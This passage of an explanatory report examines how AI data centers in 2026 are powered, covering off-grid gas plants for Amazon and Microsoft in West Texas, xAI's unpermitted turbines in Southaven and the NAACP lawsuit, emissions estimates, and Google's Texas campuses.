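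The timing of the deals is evidence against the pledge having had a large effect. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had all made their main nuclear commitments before Trump announced it, for reasons of their own. Pendleton and Schuessler call the pledge "vague and legally toothless" and say that it largely restates what the bigger companies and more sophisticated utilities were already doing. Their survey, published three months after the signing, includes no new reactor order that resulted from the pledge. Three months is a short time to negotiate such an order, so this is weak evidence about the long run, but it does mean that supporters cannot cite the existing deals as proof that the pledge worked. A contract signed after March 2026 for an unbuilt reactor, in which the buyer also took on some of the risk of overruns, would be much better evidence for Bell's forecast.

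The additive test could work against nuclear power for some years. It seems to rule out the quickest nuclear purchase, a contract with a running plant, while it allows any new gas plant. A company that needs 500 MW in 2028 and wants to follow the pledge strictly has few nuclear options, since both restarts already have buyers.

Such a company might still sign for a reactor due in 2035 and use gas until then. The pledge sets no deadline, so the company could count the reactor toward its promise from the day it signed. But by 2035 it will already have paid for the gas turbines, and running them will cost little more than fuel and maintenance, while the price of the reactor's power has to cover the whole cost of building it. The gas plant will therefore be hard to replace unless the company needs both plants by then or cares enough about its emissions to pay the difference.

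## Amazon and Microsoft in West Texas: gas plants off the grid

Companies that need power by 2028 can't wait for new nuclear reactors. In the summer of 2026, Amazon and Microsoft each confirmed plans for a data center campus in the West Texas desert that will run on its own gas plant, with no connection to the public grid when it opens. Amazon's campus is at GW Ranch in Pecos County, and Microsoft's is about 30 miles to the west in Reeves County, next to a planned gas plant called Project Kilby.

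Both projects easily meet the pledge's first commitment, since the plants are new and the two companies say they will pay for the power. But developers announced both plants in 2025, before the pledge existed.

### GW Ranch

Pacifico Energy, a California company, has been developing GW Ranch since early 2024. It announced the project in August 2025 as a 5 GW off-grid power campus (Mishra, 2025, *Pacifico Energy unveils off-grid project for AI data centres*). The site covers more than 8,000 acres north of Fort Stockton. Constantyn Gieskes, the company's vice president of project development, says in Big Bend Sentinel's *Massive AI data center coming to Pecos County* (2026) that Pacifico chose the site because it wanted abundant natural gas and thousands of contiguous acres.

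Pacifico Energy said in January 2026 that it had developed, owned and operated a little over 1.75 GW of projects since 2009. That is less than a quarter of the gas capacity it planned for this one ranch.

The Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) issued the air permit that January. It covers 35 gas turbines with a combined nameplate (maximum rated) capacity of 7.65 GW. No gas plant now running in the United States is that large, according to an AFP report on CTV News. The permit also lists a nominal delivered output of 5 GW, which is closer to what the campus could count on. Pacifico said a first phase of 1 GW would start delivering power in the first half of 2027, and it listed 1.8 GW of batteries and 750 MW of solar as part of the project.

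For months, nobody outside the deal knew who would use the plant's power. *Amazon Is Behind One of the Largest Planned Gas Power Plants* (Thomas, 2026) describes how Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, identified Amazon as the customer in August. Amazon had just registered three data center buildings in Pecos County with the state. One filing, the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026), names Amazon Data Services as the owner of a $300 million building on Highway 18, which runs past GW Ranch. Cleanview then found from satellite images that crews had begun clearing land at the site described in the air permit. Amazon confirmed to Cleanview that it had acquired the site and planned to buy power from the plant.

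Until 2026, all of Amazon's data centers had run on grid power. In September, Pacifico met officials in neighboring Brewster County about a similar project northwest of Alpine (Cantrell, 2026, *Developer behind Amazon's Pecos County data center approaches Brewster County officials*).

### From the permit to an emissions estimate

The permit allows the plant to emit about 33 million US short tons (about 30 million metric tons) of greenhouse gases a year, nearly all carbon dioxide. The exact figure in the application was 33,212,285 short tons, according to TCEQ's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application*.

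If all 35 turbines ran at full power all year, they would generate about 67 TWh. Emitting the 33 million tons the permit allows would then mean a rate of 0.49 tons per megawatt-hour. If the plant instead delivered 5 GW all year with the same emissions, it would generate 43.8 TWh, and the rate would be 0.75 tons per megawatt-hour.

The lower rate is more believable. A modern combined-cycle plant emits roughly 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, and 0.75 would be very high for new gas turbines. Idle turbines burn no gas, so a plant delivering 5 GW should stay well below its ceiling. At 0.49 tons per megawatt-hour, it would emit about 21.6 million tons a year. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because turbines burn more fuel per megawatt-hour at part load.

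The planned gas supply is consistent with this estimate. Pacifico's main pipeline would carry 1 billion cubic feet a day. Burning a thousand cubic feet of gas releases about 121 pounds of carbon dioxide, so burning the pipeline's full supply would release about 22 million tons a year. The site will have other gas connections, so the plant's emissions could be higher, but the pipeline's size suggests that Pacifico was planning for about 5 GW.

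An air permit sets a legal maximum on emissions. Developers have good reason to request enough to cover every turbine running at full power all year, because exceeding the limit would break the law and staying under it has little downside. The Kilby developers seem to have calculated their figure the same way. TCEQ's separate *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Initial Application* for their 2.67 GW plant lists 11.56 million tons a year, which also works out to 0.49 tons per megawatt-hour if the plant runs at full power all year.

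The other reason for caution is that the campus will grow slowly. Cleanview lists the second building as a 75 MW data center due in 2027, and the tenth as the same size and due in 2030. Ten such buildings would draw 750 MW. Cleanview also lists a 4,000 MW expansion, which would bring the total to 4,750 MW, close to the plant's nominal output. But it gives no date for the expansion, which makes up more than four-fifths of that demand.

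The table applies the rate of 0.49 tons per megawatt-hour to each stage, assuming that the campus draws constant power.

| Stage of GW Ranch | Constant output | Energy per year | Emissions per year (short tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten buildings of 75 MW | 0.75 GW | 6.6 TWh | 3.2 million |
| Nominal delivered output | 5 GW | 43.8 TWh | 21.6 million |
| Every turbine at full power | 7.65 GW | 67 TWh | 33 million |

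The James H. Miller Jr. coal plant in Alabama, the largest emitter among American power plants in 2024, released more than 20 million tons of carbon dioxide that year, according to Webb (2026), in *Amazon to run West Texas data center on massive gas plant*. GW Ranch's emissions ceiling is about 1.6 times the Miller plant's actual emissions. At 5 GW, GW Ranch would emit about as much as the Miller plant, and with only its first ten buildings in use it would emit less than a sixth as much. If Amazon builds nearly all of the project, it could become the country's largest source of greenhouse gases in the 2030s, though some headlines already call it that.

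Gabriel Collins, an energy researcher at Rice University, expects plants like this to start up about 100 MW at a time over several years, and thinks some may never reach full size. In Inside Climate News' *Developer Calls GW Ranch in Pecos County, Texas, the ‘Largest Power Project’*, he says that even a small fraction of what the permit allows would be "a tremendous facility". The permit's limit also lets Amazon keep expanding for years without asking the state for a larger allowance.

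### Amazon's defense and its critics

Amazon says the plant will not raise electricity costs for Texas families, because the campus will run on new on-site generation and Amazon will pay the full cost. This is largely right for the costs of power plants and transmission lines, because the campus will not draw on the public grid when it opens.

Off-grid gas plants could still raise household electricity bills by pushing up the price of gas, which Texas uses to make much of its electricity. Collins calculates that GW Ranch would burn between 1 and 2 billion cubic feet a day at full capacity, equal to 4 to 7% of 2025 production in the Permian Basin, the oil and gas region around the site. The effect on households is probably small for now because the region has more gas than its pipelines can carry away, but it could grow if many more such plants are built.

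Critics mostly object to the emissions. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, argues that any savings on utility bills will probably come with harm to the country, the planet and people in West Texas. Luke Metzger, who runs the advocacy group Environment Texas, told Webb that the ERCOT grid has growing amounts of wind, solar and batteries, but that asking data centers to bring their own power will lead them to "just build gas plants" instead of buying from the grid.

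In the short run, a sudden 5 GW of extra demand on the grid would also make existing gas and coal plants generate more power, as a defender of Amazon could point out. Over several years, the result depends on what developers build to meet the demand, and Metzger has good evidence on this point. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) reports that more than 90 GW of capacity was under construction nationwide in August 2026, most of it solar, wind and batteries. A campus that relies entirely on its own turbines would benefit little from that cleaner supply.

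Amazon says it still aims to reach net-zero carbon emissions by 2040 and cites 10 GW of carbon-free projects it has supported in Texas since 2010. If those projects have an average capacity factor of 35%, they generate about 31 TWh a year, less than the 43.8 TWh that GW Ranch would produce at 5 GW. Amazon also says they supply its existing data centers, so they can't cover the new one as well. A turbine that starts in 2027 will be thirteen years old in 2040, which is young for a power plant. To meet its goal, Amazon would have to stop using the plant, capture its carbon dioxide or offset the remaining emissions.

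On-site solar would supply little of the campus's electricity. Amazon says only that it is "exploring opportunities" for solar and batteries, although Pacifico had presented both as part of the project. At a capacity factor of 25%, the full 750 MW of panels would generate 1.6 TWh a year, less than 4% of what the campus would consume at 5 GW.

Amazon also says it has designed the campus to move to grid service "as interconnection timelines allow". The move would cut emissions if Amazon then bought grid power and kept the turbines mainly for emergencies. But the turbines could also run as much as before, with their spare output sold to other customers. Amazon hasn't said which it intends, and it has given no date for the move. Pacifico's original application described a plant that could not sell to the grid, so exports would require changes to that plan.

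The environmental group Stand.earth has accepted that the permit is settled and is trying to influence the later phases. Its campaign page, *Stop Amazon's Texas Gas Plant* (Prime Members for Cleaner Amazon), asks the company not to power any further phases with gas, arguing that most of the pollution would come from phases that don't exist yet. The table above supports this claim, since the first ten buildings account for about a tenth of the permitted emissions.

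### Kilby

The oil company Chevron is developing the plant that will supply Microsoft. In November 2025, Chevron announced plans for its first power plant to supply AI data centers. *Microsoft and Chevron enter exclusivity deal* (Blum, 2026) reported on 1 April 2026 that Microsoft had agreed to negotiate exclusively, after Chevron had spent months negotiating with possible customers. Chevron then planned a capacity of 2.5 GW, with room to grow to 5 GW, and the plant could start supplying power as early as late 2027.

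The companies signed the final agreement in June. Chevron will build about 2.67 GW in stages, and Microsoft will buy the power for twenty years, according to Chevron (2026). Chevron now expects first power in 2028. Most of the capacity will come from large GE Vernova turbines, and the rest from gas turbines made by Solar Turbines, a Caterpillar subsidiary.

Chevron's partner is Joulent, the power development arm of the investment firm Engine No. 1. Joulent brought turbines it had reserved and experience in developing the project, while Chevron brought land, gas and the ability to manage very large construction jobs.

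Microsoft says in *Powering the next wave of AI* (2026) that it is paying for the new generation and that the campus will add about 2 GW to its data center capacity. It will pay through the twenty-year contract, while Chevron and its partner finance the plant and hope for a mid-teens percentage return each year. This arrangement, like Microsoft's nuclear agreement at Three Mile Island, lets the company avoid owning a power station.

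A constant draw of 2 GW would amount to 17.5 TWh a year. At 0.49 tons per megawatt-hour, Kilby would emit about 8.6 million tons, a quarter less than the 11.56 million in the application. Microsoft says the plant will have equipment to reduce nitrogen oxides, which form smog, but that equipment will not reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Chevron has said it might capture carbon and add solar power later. Microsoft has contracts for 4.7 GW of renewable electricity elsewhere in Texas, though it has not linked them to this campus.

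Kilby was at an earlier stage than GW Ranch when the companies announced it. The state was still taking comments on the air permit at a meeting on 10 June, according to TCEQ's *Public Meeting*. Construction had not started by the day of the announcement, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026), and Chevron planned to make its final investment decision by the end of the year. The power contract strongly suggests that the project will go ahead, but Chevron could still delay or change the plant.

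### Why the turbines and the gas decided the deal

Engine No. 1 had reserved about 4 GW of gas turbines over the previous three years, starting before it had partnered with Chevron or found a customer for the power. It had also bought transformers and breakers, which are scarce too. Joulent's finance chief, Brian Boland, says in Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026) that these early purchases were "critical" to meeting Microsoft's 2028 date.

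Gas plants are quicker to build than reactors only for developers that already have turbines. Lead times for new turbines had stretched to as long as seven or eight years. A developer that ordered in June 2026 and faced the longest wait would get its turbines in 2033 or 2034, after the earliest delivery dates for some of the new reactors that Meta has agreed to support.

Engine No. 1 took a risk by reserving turbines before it had a customer. If demand for AI had faltered, it might have had to sell its places in the queue at a loss. Instead, those places became valuable because even a company with plenty of money could not easily buy them. Pacifico used the same selling point for GW Ranch, telling potential customers in January that it had already secured its turbines.

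The other advantage was cheap gas. Oil wells in the Permian Basin also produce large amounts of gas, and producers want to keep pumping oil even when nobody nearby needs the gas. The pipelines out of the region are often full, so the local price, set at a trading point called the Waha Hub, is usually far below prices elsewhere. Producers sometimes even have to pay to get rid of their gas (Lee, 2026, *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas*).

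Data centers can use this gas more easily than most other customers because they can be built near the gas field and send their output over fiber-optic cables. Kilby needs only about 20 miles of pipeline to reach the Waha Hub, and GW Ranch needs about 15. Chevron also benefits because Kilby gives it a steady local buyer in the Permian, where it produces oil and gas equivalent to more than a million barrels of oil a day.

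Cheaper gas can reduce fuel costs substantially. A plant emitting 0.49 tons per megawatt-hour burns about 8,100 cubic feet of gas to make each megawatt-hour. That fuel costs about $24 at a hypothetical gas price of $3 per thousand cubic feet, and about $8 at $1. A campus that draws a constant 2 GW would save roughly $285 million a year at the lower price.

### The value of starting early

Cheap fuel matters more because connecting to the grid is slow. Power Magazine estimates the wait in ERCOT at five to seven years, so a project that joined the queue in mid-2026 would connect between 2031 and 2033. In August, Governor Greg Abbott added to the uncertainty by ordering an audit of proposed data centers before they could connect. *How Chevron became the AI darling of Big Oil* (Blum, 2026) points out that Kilby can proceed anyway because it doesn't need a connection. Texas officials had already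 been encouraging data centers to bring their own power.

Other states have similar delays. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that in Virginia, the developer Vantage turned to on-site gas turbines after the local utility said a connection would take many years.

Suppose a 1 GW data center earns $2 billion a year after costs, and off-grid power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than grid power. The extra cost is $175 million a year, or $3.5 billion over twenty years. If building off the grid lets the data center open three years sooner, the company earns an additional $6 billion, most of it before it has paid much of the extra cost. Amazon had good reason to think this way. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in July that demand for computing exceeded what the company's data centers could supply.

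The same reasoning explains why climate goals had less influence than they used to. Chevron executive Jeff Gustavson told Blum that technology companies used to talk to Chevron only about renewable power, but that this began to change about two years earlier as speed and reliability became more urgent. Gustavson is selling gas, so he has an interest in this account, but Metzger gives much the same explanation from the other side.

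Texas also issues air permits quickly. Pacifico applied on 4 August 2025, and the state completed its technical review and prepared a draft permit by 4 December, according to TCEQ's *Aviso de Solicitud y Decisión Preliminar*. Final approval came in January, less than six months after the application. Smaller plants can get permits even faster. Misae Gas Power applied on 23 December to install 206 gas generators near San Antonio, with a total capacity of 519 MW, and had its permit by 14 January. By comparison, Trump set an eighteen-month limit for decisions on new reactors in order to speed them up.

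The speed has a downside for neighbors. When residents of Blue, east of Austin, asked for a hearing on a 1.2 GW gas plant, the commission rejected the request at a public meeting. Travis Brown, a spokesperson for the residents, told Inside Climate News that the rejection took 45 seconds.

Federal air rules put some limit on how many plants can share an area by capping the pollution that new sources can add to the surrounding air. According to the notice for GW Ranch, the plant and other nearby sources would use up an estimated 6.2 of the 9 micrograms per cubic meter allowed for fine particles over a day. A second plant of that size next door could therefore have trouble getting a permit, although one in another county might not.

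### Spare turbines

An off-grid campus needs its own reserves, which helps explain why GW Ranch has 7.65 GW of turbines for 5 GW of nominal output and Kilby has 2.67 GW for a campus of about 2 GW. Some of the difference has other causes, such as hot weather, which reduces a gas turbine's output.

Pacifico promises that power will be available more than 99.99% of the time, so the campus could be short of power for at most about 53 minutes a year. A simple way to estimate how many spare turbines this takes is to assume that all 35 turbines are the same size, about 219 MW each, that each works 90% of the time, and that breakdowns and maintenance happen independently.

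On average, 31 or 32 turbines would be working. But the company can't promise the average, because on some days fewer would be available. The chance that at least *k* of the 35 are working is

P(at least *k*) = Σ C(35, *j*) × 0.9^*j* × 0.1^(35−*j*), summed from *j* = *k* to 35,

where C(35, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* turbines from 35. For 24 turbines, the result is 99.991%, just enough to meet the promise. For 25 it is 99.96%, which is too low. The company could therefore commit to the output of 24 turbines, or about 5.2 GW, and would need the other eleven as spares. That is remarkably close to the 5 GW in the permit.

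Small plants have a harder time meeting the same standard. With only five such turbines, about the size of Pacifico's first phase, the company could count on just one, or on two if it accepted about four hours of shortage a year. A developer can avoid this problem by using many smaller units, and can also add batteries or diesel generators. At Kilby, batteries will cover sudden changes in the data center's demand and give the operator time to start another turbine when one fails.

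These spare turbines are expensive. The developer of GW Ranch has to buy 1.53 GW of turbines for every gigawatt of nominal output. At Kilby, the ratio is about 1.3 if the campus draws the full 2 GW.

These plants also make the turbine shortage worse. S&P Global counted orders for 51 GW of gas turbines in 2025 and another 18 GW in the first quarter of 2026. If orders continue at the first-quarter pace, they will total 72 GW in 2026, above the peak of 66 GW set in 2000. After that peak, annual orders fell and stayed at 11 GW or less through 2023. Because of that slump, manufacturers may hesitate to build new factories even with long backlogs, and buyers who need turbines soon will have to pay more for them.

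Because of the shortage, developers who can't get large, efficient turbines may settle for smaller ones that burn more gas for the same output. AFP reported that behind-the-meter plants generally use less efficient and more polluting equipment than utilities do. Kilby is better placed than many of these plants because of its large GE Vernova turbines.

### Relying on one fuel

Spare turbines can cover for one that breaks down, but all of them stop if the gas supply does. In February 2021, a winter storm froze gas wells and equipment across Texas, which helped cause days of blackouts. A second pipeline makes a campus safer, but both pipelines may carry gas from the same field, where the wells could freeze. Batteries sized to cover the loss of a turbine would not last through a storm of several days.

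Gas prices are a slower risk. Kilby's contract will run until about 2048, and the discount at the Waha Hub exists only because the region lacks pipelines. If companies build enough new ones, Permian gas will sell for nearly as much as gas elsewhere. Doug Giuffre of S&P Global expects demand from data centers and liquefied natural gas exports to push prices up in some regions. A fall in oil prices could also make gas more expensive, because producers would drill fewer wells and less gas would come up with the oil.

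Boland thinks the discount will last. The Permian produces a little over 25 billion cubic feet of gas a day, and he expects oil production to maintain the surplus even as data centers use more gas. GW Ranch (5 GW) and Kilby (2 GW) would together burn about 1.4 billion cubic feet a day, between 5 and 6% of that output, so he is probably right about the effect of these two plants. The effect of twenty years of new plants and pipelines is less certain. Joulent alone has about 25 GW of projects in development. It does not plan to build them all in the Permian, but if it did, they would use nearly a fifth of the region's current production.

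Each increase of $1 per thousand cubic feet in the price of gas would add about $140 million a year to the cost of supplying a constant 2 GW. Chevron says its income from Kilby will not depend on oil and gas price cycles, which suggests that Microsoft may bear at least part of the risk of higher gas prices. Microsoft can probably afford it, because $140 million a year is small next to the cost of a campus this size, and the company would have lost much more by waiting for the grid.

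A later grid connection would ease most of these problems. The campus could draw power from other plants when its own turbines failed or gas became expensive, and the owner could sell power from otherwise idle spare turbines. Boland says Joulent has already secured the equipment to connect Kilby. But the companies will have bought most of the spare turbines before the campus connects, and Gustavson told Blum there was no urgency to do so.

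## xAI in Memphis and Southaven: temporary turbines and local air pollution

xAI was running a data center on its own gas turbines about two years before Amazon and Microsoft confirmed their plans for West Texas. Its turbines are much smaller than those at Kilby and arrive on trailers, so the company could have them running within months. It has run dozens of them without air permits, in a metropolitan area of more than a million people.

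### How the fleet grew

xAI announced its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, in June 2024. The site had a grid connection of only 8 MW when construction began, according to the energy news site Latitude Media, and turbines helped the company bring its computers online in 122 days. Within a few months, members of the public discovered that 35 turbines were running there without permits, according to a legal notice published by Earthjustice, an environmental law group.

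xAI later obtained permits for 15 turbines at Colossus 1. Owen (2026), in *xAI Got Permits for 15 Turbines and Ran 35*, summarizes a CNBC documentary in which the data center's demand damaged the turbines. xAI then moved the site to grid power from the Tennessee Valley Authority and kept gas units and batteries as backup. If this account is right, turbines really were a temporary main supply for Colossus 1.

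Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but most of its turbines are about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough power on the company's schedule. The table shows how the Southaven fleet grew.

| Date | Turbines in Southaven | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | Not known |
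| 5 November 2025 | 18, all running | About 400 MW |
| 3 March 2026, the day before xAI signed the pledge | 27 | At least 495 MW |
| 14 April 2026 | 33 | Not known |
| June 2026 | 57 | Not known |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW |

The figures up to April come from lawsuit filings by the NAACP, a civil rights organization. The June count, reported in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), also comes from court filings. Mississippi regulators made the July count, which Gaffney reports.

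About 70% of the turbine capacity arrived after the pledge was signed. This is new supply that xAI is paying for, so it seems to satisfy the pledge's first commitment. But xAI had relied on portable turbines since 2024 and had been installing them in Southaven since August 2025, so it probably would have added more without the pledge.

### What small turbines burn and emit

The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) lists the 27 turbines that were on site when xAI signed. Fourteen are SMT-130s of 13 MW each, twelve are TM2500s of 22 or 25 MW, and one is a 25 MW M35. The TM2500 is an aeroderivative turbine, a small gas turbine derived from a jet engine.

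Utilities mostly use turbines like these for the few hours a year when demand is highest. They start quickly, but they waste the exhaust heat that a combined-cycle plant would use. A combined-cycle plant typically burns about 6.5 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour, while a small turbine burns about 10 million, roughly 50% more. The extra fuel use matters little in a plant that runs for 200 hours a year, but a data center needs power for all 8,760 hours of the year.

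Burning gas at high temperatures also produces nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs. Operators can reduce NOx formation by injecting water to cool the flame. Selective catalytic reduction is more effective and uses ammonia and a catalyst to turn most of the NOx in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. At Southaven, only the fourteen SMT-130s had catalysts in the spring of 2026.

The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) gives figures for estimating the NOx rate of the other turbines. When xAI added six turbines without catalysts in March and April, the plant's potential emissions rose from 1,733 to 2,508 short tons a year, or about 129 tons per turbine. A 25 MW turbine running all year generates 219,000 megawatt-hours, so if the six are about that size, each emits 1.2 pounds per megawatt-hour. The other NOx figures in the table assume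 that a catalyst leaves two parts per million of NOx in the exhaust.

| Plant | Gas burned per megawatt-hour | NOx per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant with catalyst | 6.5 million Btu | 0.05 pounds |
| Small turbine with catalyst | 10 million Btu | 0.07 pounds |
| Small turbine with water injection only | 10 million Btu | 1.2 pounds |

Most of the difference in NOx comes from the catalyst rather than the type of turbine. However, a catalyst does not reduce the extra fuel use or the resulting carbon dioxide emissions.

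At full power all year, the 27 turbines would generate about 4.3 TWh. A combined-cycle plant with a catalyst would emit about 110 tons of NOx to generate that much electricity, compared with the 1,733 tons the NAACP estimates for xAI's turbines. xAI's turbines would also burn more gas than the combined-cycle plant, and the extra fuel would cost xAI about $46 million a year at a hypothetical gas price of $3 per million Btu.

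### The permit exemption

Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before building a major new source of air pollution. It must model the effect on local air, let the public comment, and install the best available pollution controls. The NAACP says these requirements apply to any source that could emit 250 tons of NOx a year, and the 27 turbines could emit nearly seven times as much.

On 25 July 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality that it planned to install temporary turbines in Southaven. Four days later, the department replied in a two-paragraph letter that the turbines were exempt. It considered them "mobile" because each would stay on a trailer, and "temporary" because each was meant to remain for less than twelve months.

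Because the twelve-month limit applies to each turbine separately, a company could in principle run a site for years by replacing one trailer-mounted turbine with another.

The NAACP argues that the exemption for mobile sources covers vehicles such as cars and trains, which pollute as they move. Federal standards treat a turbine as stationary if it does not propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the plaintiffs describe the machines as weighing more than 200,000 pounds each and measuring about 100 feet long. xAI had also laid concrete pads under them and built exhaust stacks about three stories high. The NAACP takes these as signs that xAI meant the site to last.

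The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said in January 2026 that temporary turbines still need permits if their emissions exceed the thresholds. Mississippi kept its own position, and thermal drone footage in Floodlight's *A different set of rules* showed unpermitted turbines still running afterward. The EPA has since said it is considering "regulatory flexibilities" for portable units, so its position may soften.

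In December 2025, the Shelby County Air Pollution Control Board dismissed as moot an appeal by the NAACP and another group in the dispute over Colossus 1 in Memphis, according to *Primary documents*, an anonymous online compilation.

xAI did apply for a permit for a separate set of permanent turbines in Southaven. Mississippi approved 41 of them on 10 March 2026, six days after the pledge signing, despite strong local opposition (as described in Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*). The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed, according to Rozier, in *Elon Musk’s xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*. The permit does not cover the temporary turbines.

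The permitted fleet would emit almost 425 tons of NOx a year, about a sixth of what the 33 turbines on site in April could emit. xAI's subsidiary applied for the permit on 22 August 2025 and received it less than seven months later, though people often say such permits take years.

### The lawsuit

The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. It wants the court to stop the unpermitted turbines until they have permits and proper controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

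On 15 June, the US Department of Justice sided with xAI in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking the court to let the government join the case and then to dismiss the case. A Pentagon official supported the motion with a sworn declaration that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was one of only four proprietary frontier models that could support national security work. In October, xAI told a federal appeals court that the American military was relying on Grok for targeting in a current conflict.

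Judge Debra Brown allowed the government to join the case but on 19 October refused to let it end the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). On 30 October she rejected xAI's motion to dismiss. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that she found the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She agreed that Mississippi had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but said this view did not bind the court. Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Court Rejects SpaceX’s Bid to Toss Out Southaven Turbines Lawsuit*, explains that she also found the NAACP has standing to sue under the Clean Air Act.

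The October rulings badly weaken xAI's main defense, but they do not decide whether the company is liable. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* lists no ruling on the injunction.

The potential penalty is small compared with the value of starting early. One continuous violation would cost at most about $45 million a year. Gaffney cites a Cleanview estimate that AI data centers can bring in $10 million to $12 million of revenue a year per megawatt, so one using 400 MW would bring in at least $4 billion a year. Waiting seven months for a permit would have cost such a data center more than $2 billion in revenue. The court could multiply the penalty by finding several violations, but xAI would probably worry more about an order to shut down the turbines.

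### Who lives near the turbines

*Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (Reuters, July 2026) reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal air permits. The company had said in January that it was running 27. According to emails between xAI's consultants and Mississippi regulators, which Reuters obtained through a public records request, at least 57 of the turbines were in Mississippi and two were at a site Reuters could not identify.

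The emails included manufacturers' emissions data for 30 of the Southaven turbines. Pakistan Today's *xAI turbines near Black communities face permit scrutiny* (2026) reports that Reuters estimated these turbines' emissions if they ran continuously at 80% of capacity. They would emit nearly 2,500 short tons of NOx a year, 4,000 tons of carbon monoxide, and 22 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer.

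Reuters then used census data to examine the population within five miles. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* reports the shares of Black residents on each side of the state line:

| Area | Within five miles | Rest of the county |
|---|---|---|
| DeSoto County, Mississippi | About 46% | 33% |
| Shelby County, Tennessee | About 94% | 52% |

These communities already have unusually high rates of lung disease, according to government health data. xAI did not respond to Reuters' request for comment but has defended the exemption in court filings.

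The NOx estimate is fairly reliable, since the NAACP's engineer reached almost the same total for 33 turbines. The carbon monoxide figure is much less certain, because the NAACP's estimate is only 837 tons. Both totals are estimates of what the turbines could emit, not measurements. Nicholas Mailloux, a researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Reuters that the NOx figure would put the site level with the 25 highest-emitting gas plants. That compares xAI's potential emissions with other plants' actual emissions, although turbines serving a data center probably run most of the time.

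A five-mile circle also doesn't account for wind or measure how much pollution any resident breathes. If anything, it may be too small, since modeling for xAI's permitted fleet, which would emit far less NOx, found effects above regulators' screening level for significance as far as 20 kilometers (about 12 miles) away. There is some evidence from after the turbines started at Colossus 1. In *We Are the Last of the Forgotten*, Chow (2025) reported data linking that site to surges in nearby pollution.

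Reuters had emissions data for only about half of the 57 Southaven turbines. If the others are similar, the whole fleet could emit about 4,750 tons of NOx a year. The alleged total had passed 5,000 tons by the time of the judge's ruling, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

Neighbors also live with the noise. Residents of Colonial Hills, a nearby part of Southaven, told Reuters that the turbines sound like jet engines (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*). Gaffney found that a $7 million sound wall did little to help.

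### Buying the turbine company

In May 2026, about ten weeks after the pledge was signed, Elon Musk bought APR Energy, a Florida company that owns and rents out more than 1 GW of mobile turbines. Electrek's *Elon Musk quietly buys a $1 billion gas turbine company* traces the news to a Federal Trade Commission notice dated 14 May. The named buyer is Musk, rather than xAI or SpaceX. Nobody announced a price, but a company received about $50.4 million for its 5% stake in APR's parent, which implies a total price of around $1 billion.

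APR says it can bring turbines online in as little as 30 days. APR also says on its website that it supplied 375 MW to the country's largest AI training system. It doesn't name the customer, which may well be xAI. SpaceX had separately committed more than $2.8 billion to gas turbines for data centers earlier in the year.

Buying APR gives Musk control of existing turbines, which is valuable during a shortage, but it doesn't add to the world's stock. A turbine that APR moves to Memphis increases the supply there, so it would probably count as additive under the pledge, even if another customer then has to do without it.

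### What the pledge leaves to air law

Because the pledge sets no standard for efficiency or emissions, xAI can meet the pledge's first commitment with these turbines as easily as with a combined-cycle plant. The promise to pay the "full cost" covers only the cost of power, not a neighbor's asthma treatment or lost sleep.

An agreement about electricity bills can reasonably leave air pollution to the Clean Air Act where regulators enforce the act. In Southaven, the permit process led xAI to plan a fleet with much lower NOx emissions, but the state's exemption let the company run the other turbines first. Even full enforcement would not have required a combined-cycle plant, since Mississippi permitted 41 more turbines on the condition that they have pollution controls.

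## Google in Texas: wind and solar at one campus, gas at another

Google is developing two Texas campuses with different power supplies. In Wilbarger County, near the Oklahoma border, it is building an 850 MW data center beside wind and solar farms planned by the power company AES. At the Goodnight campus in Armstrong County, southeast of Amarillo, the developer Crusoe has proposed a 933 MW gas plant to power two of the six buildings independently of the grid.

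Both plans predate the pledge. Crusoe applied for the gas plant's air permit on 30 January 2026, and Google announced the Wilbarger campus on 24 February, the day of Trump's State of the Union address.

### Wilbarger County

Google (2026) calls its approach "power first", meaning the data center will start up alongside new plants built to meet its demand. The power company AES (2026) says it secured the land and the grid connection and will own and run the plants. Google will buy their output for twenty years. AES will also be the campus's electricity retailer, so it will arrange the rest of the supply.

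Neither announcement gives the size of the plants. Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas* cites a December 2025 AES filing that describes 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind. The wind farm should start in August 2027.

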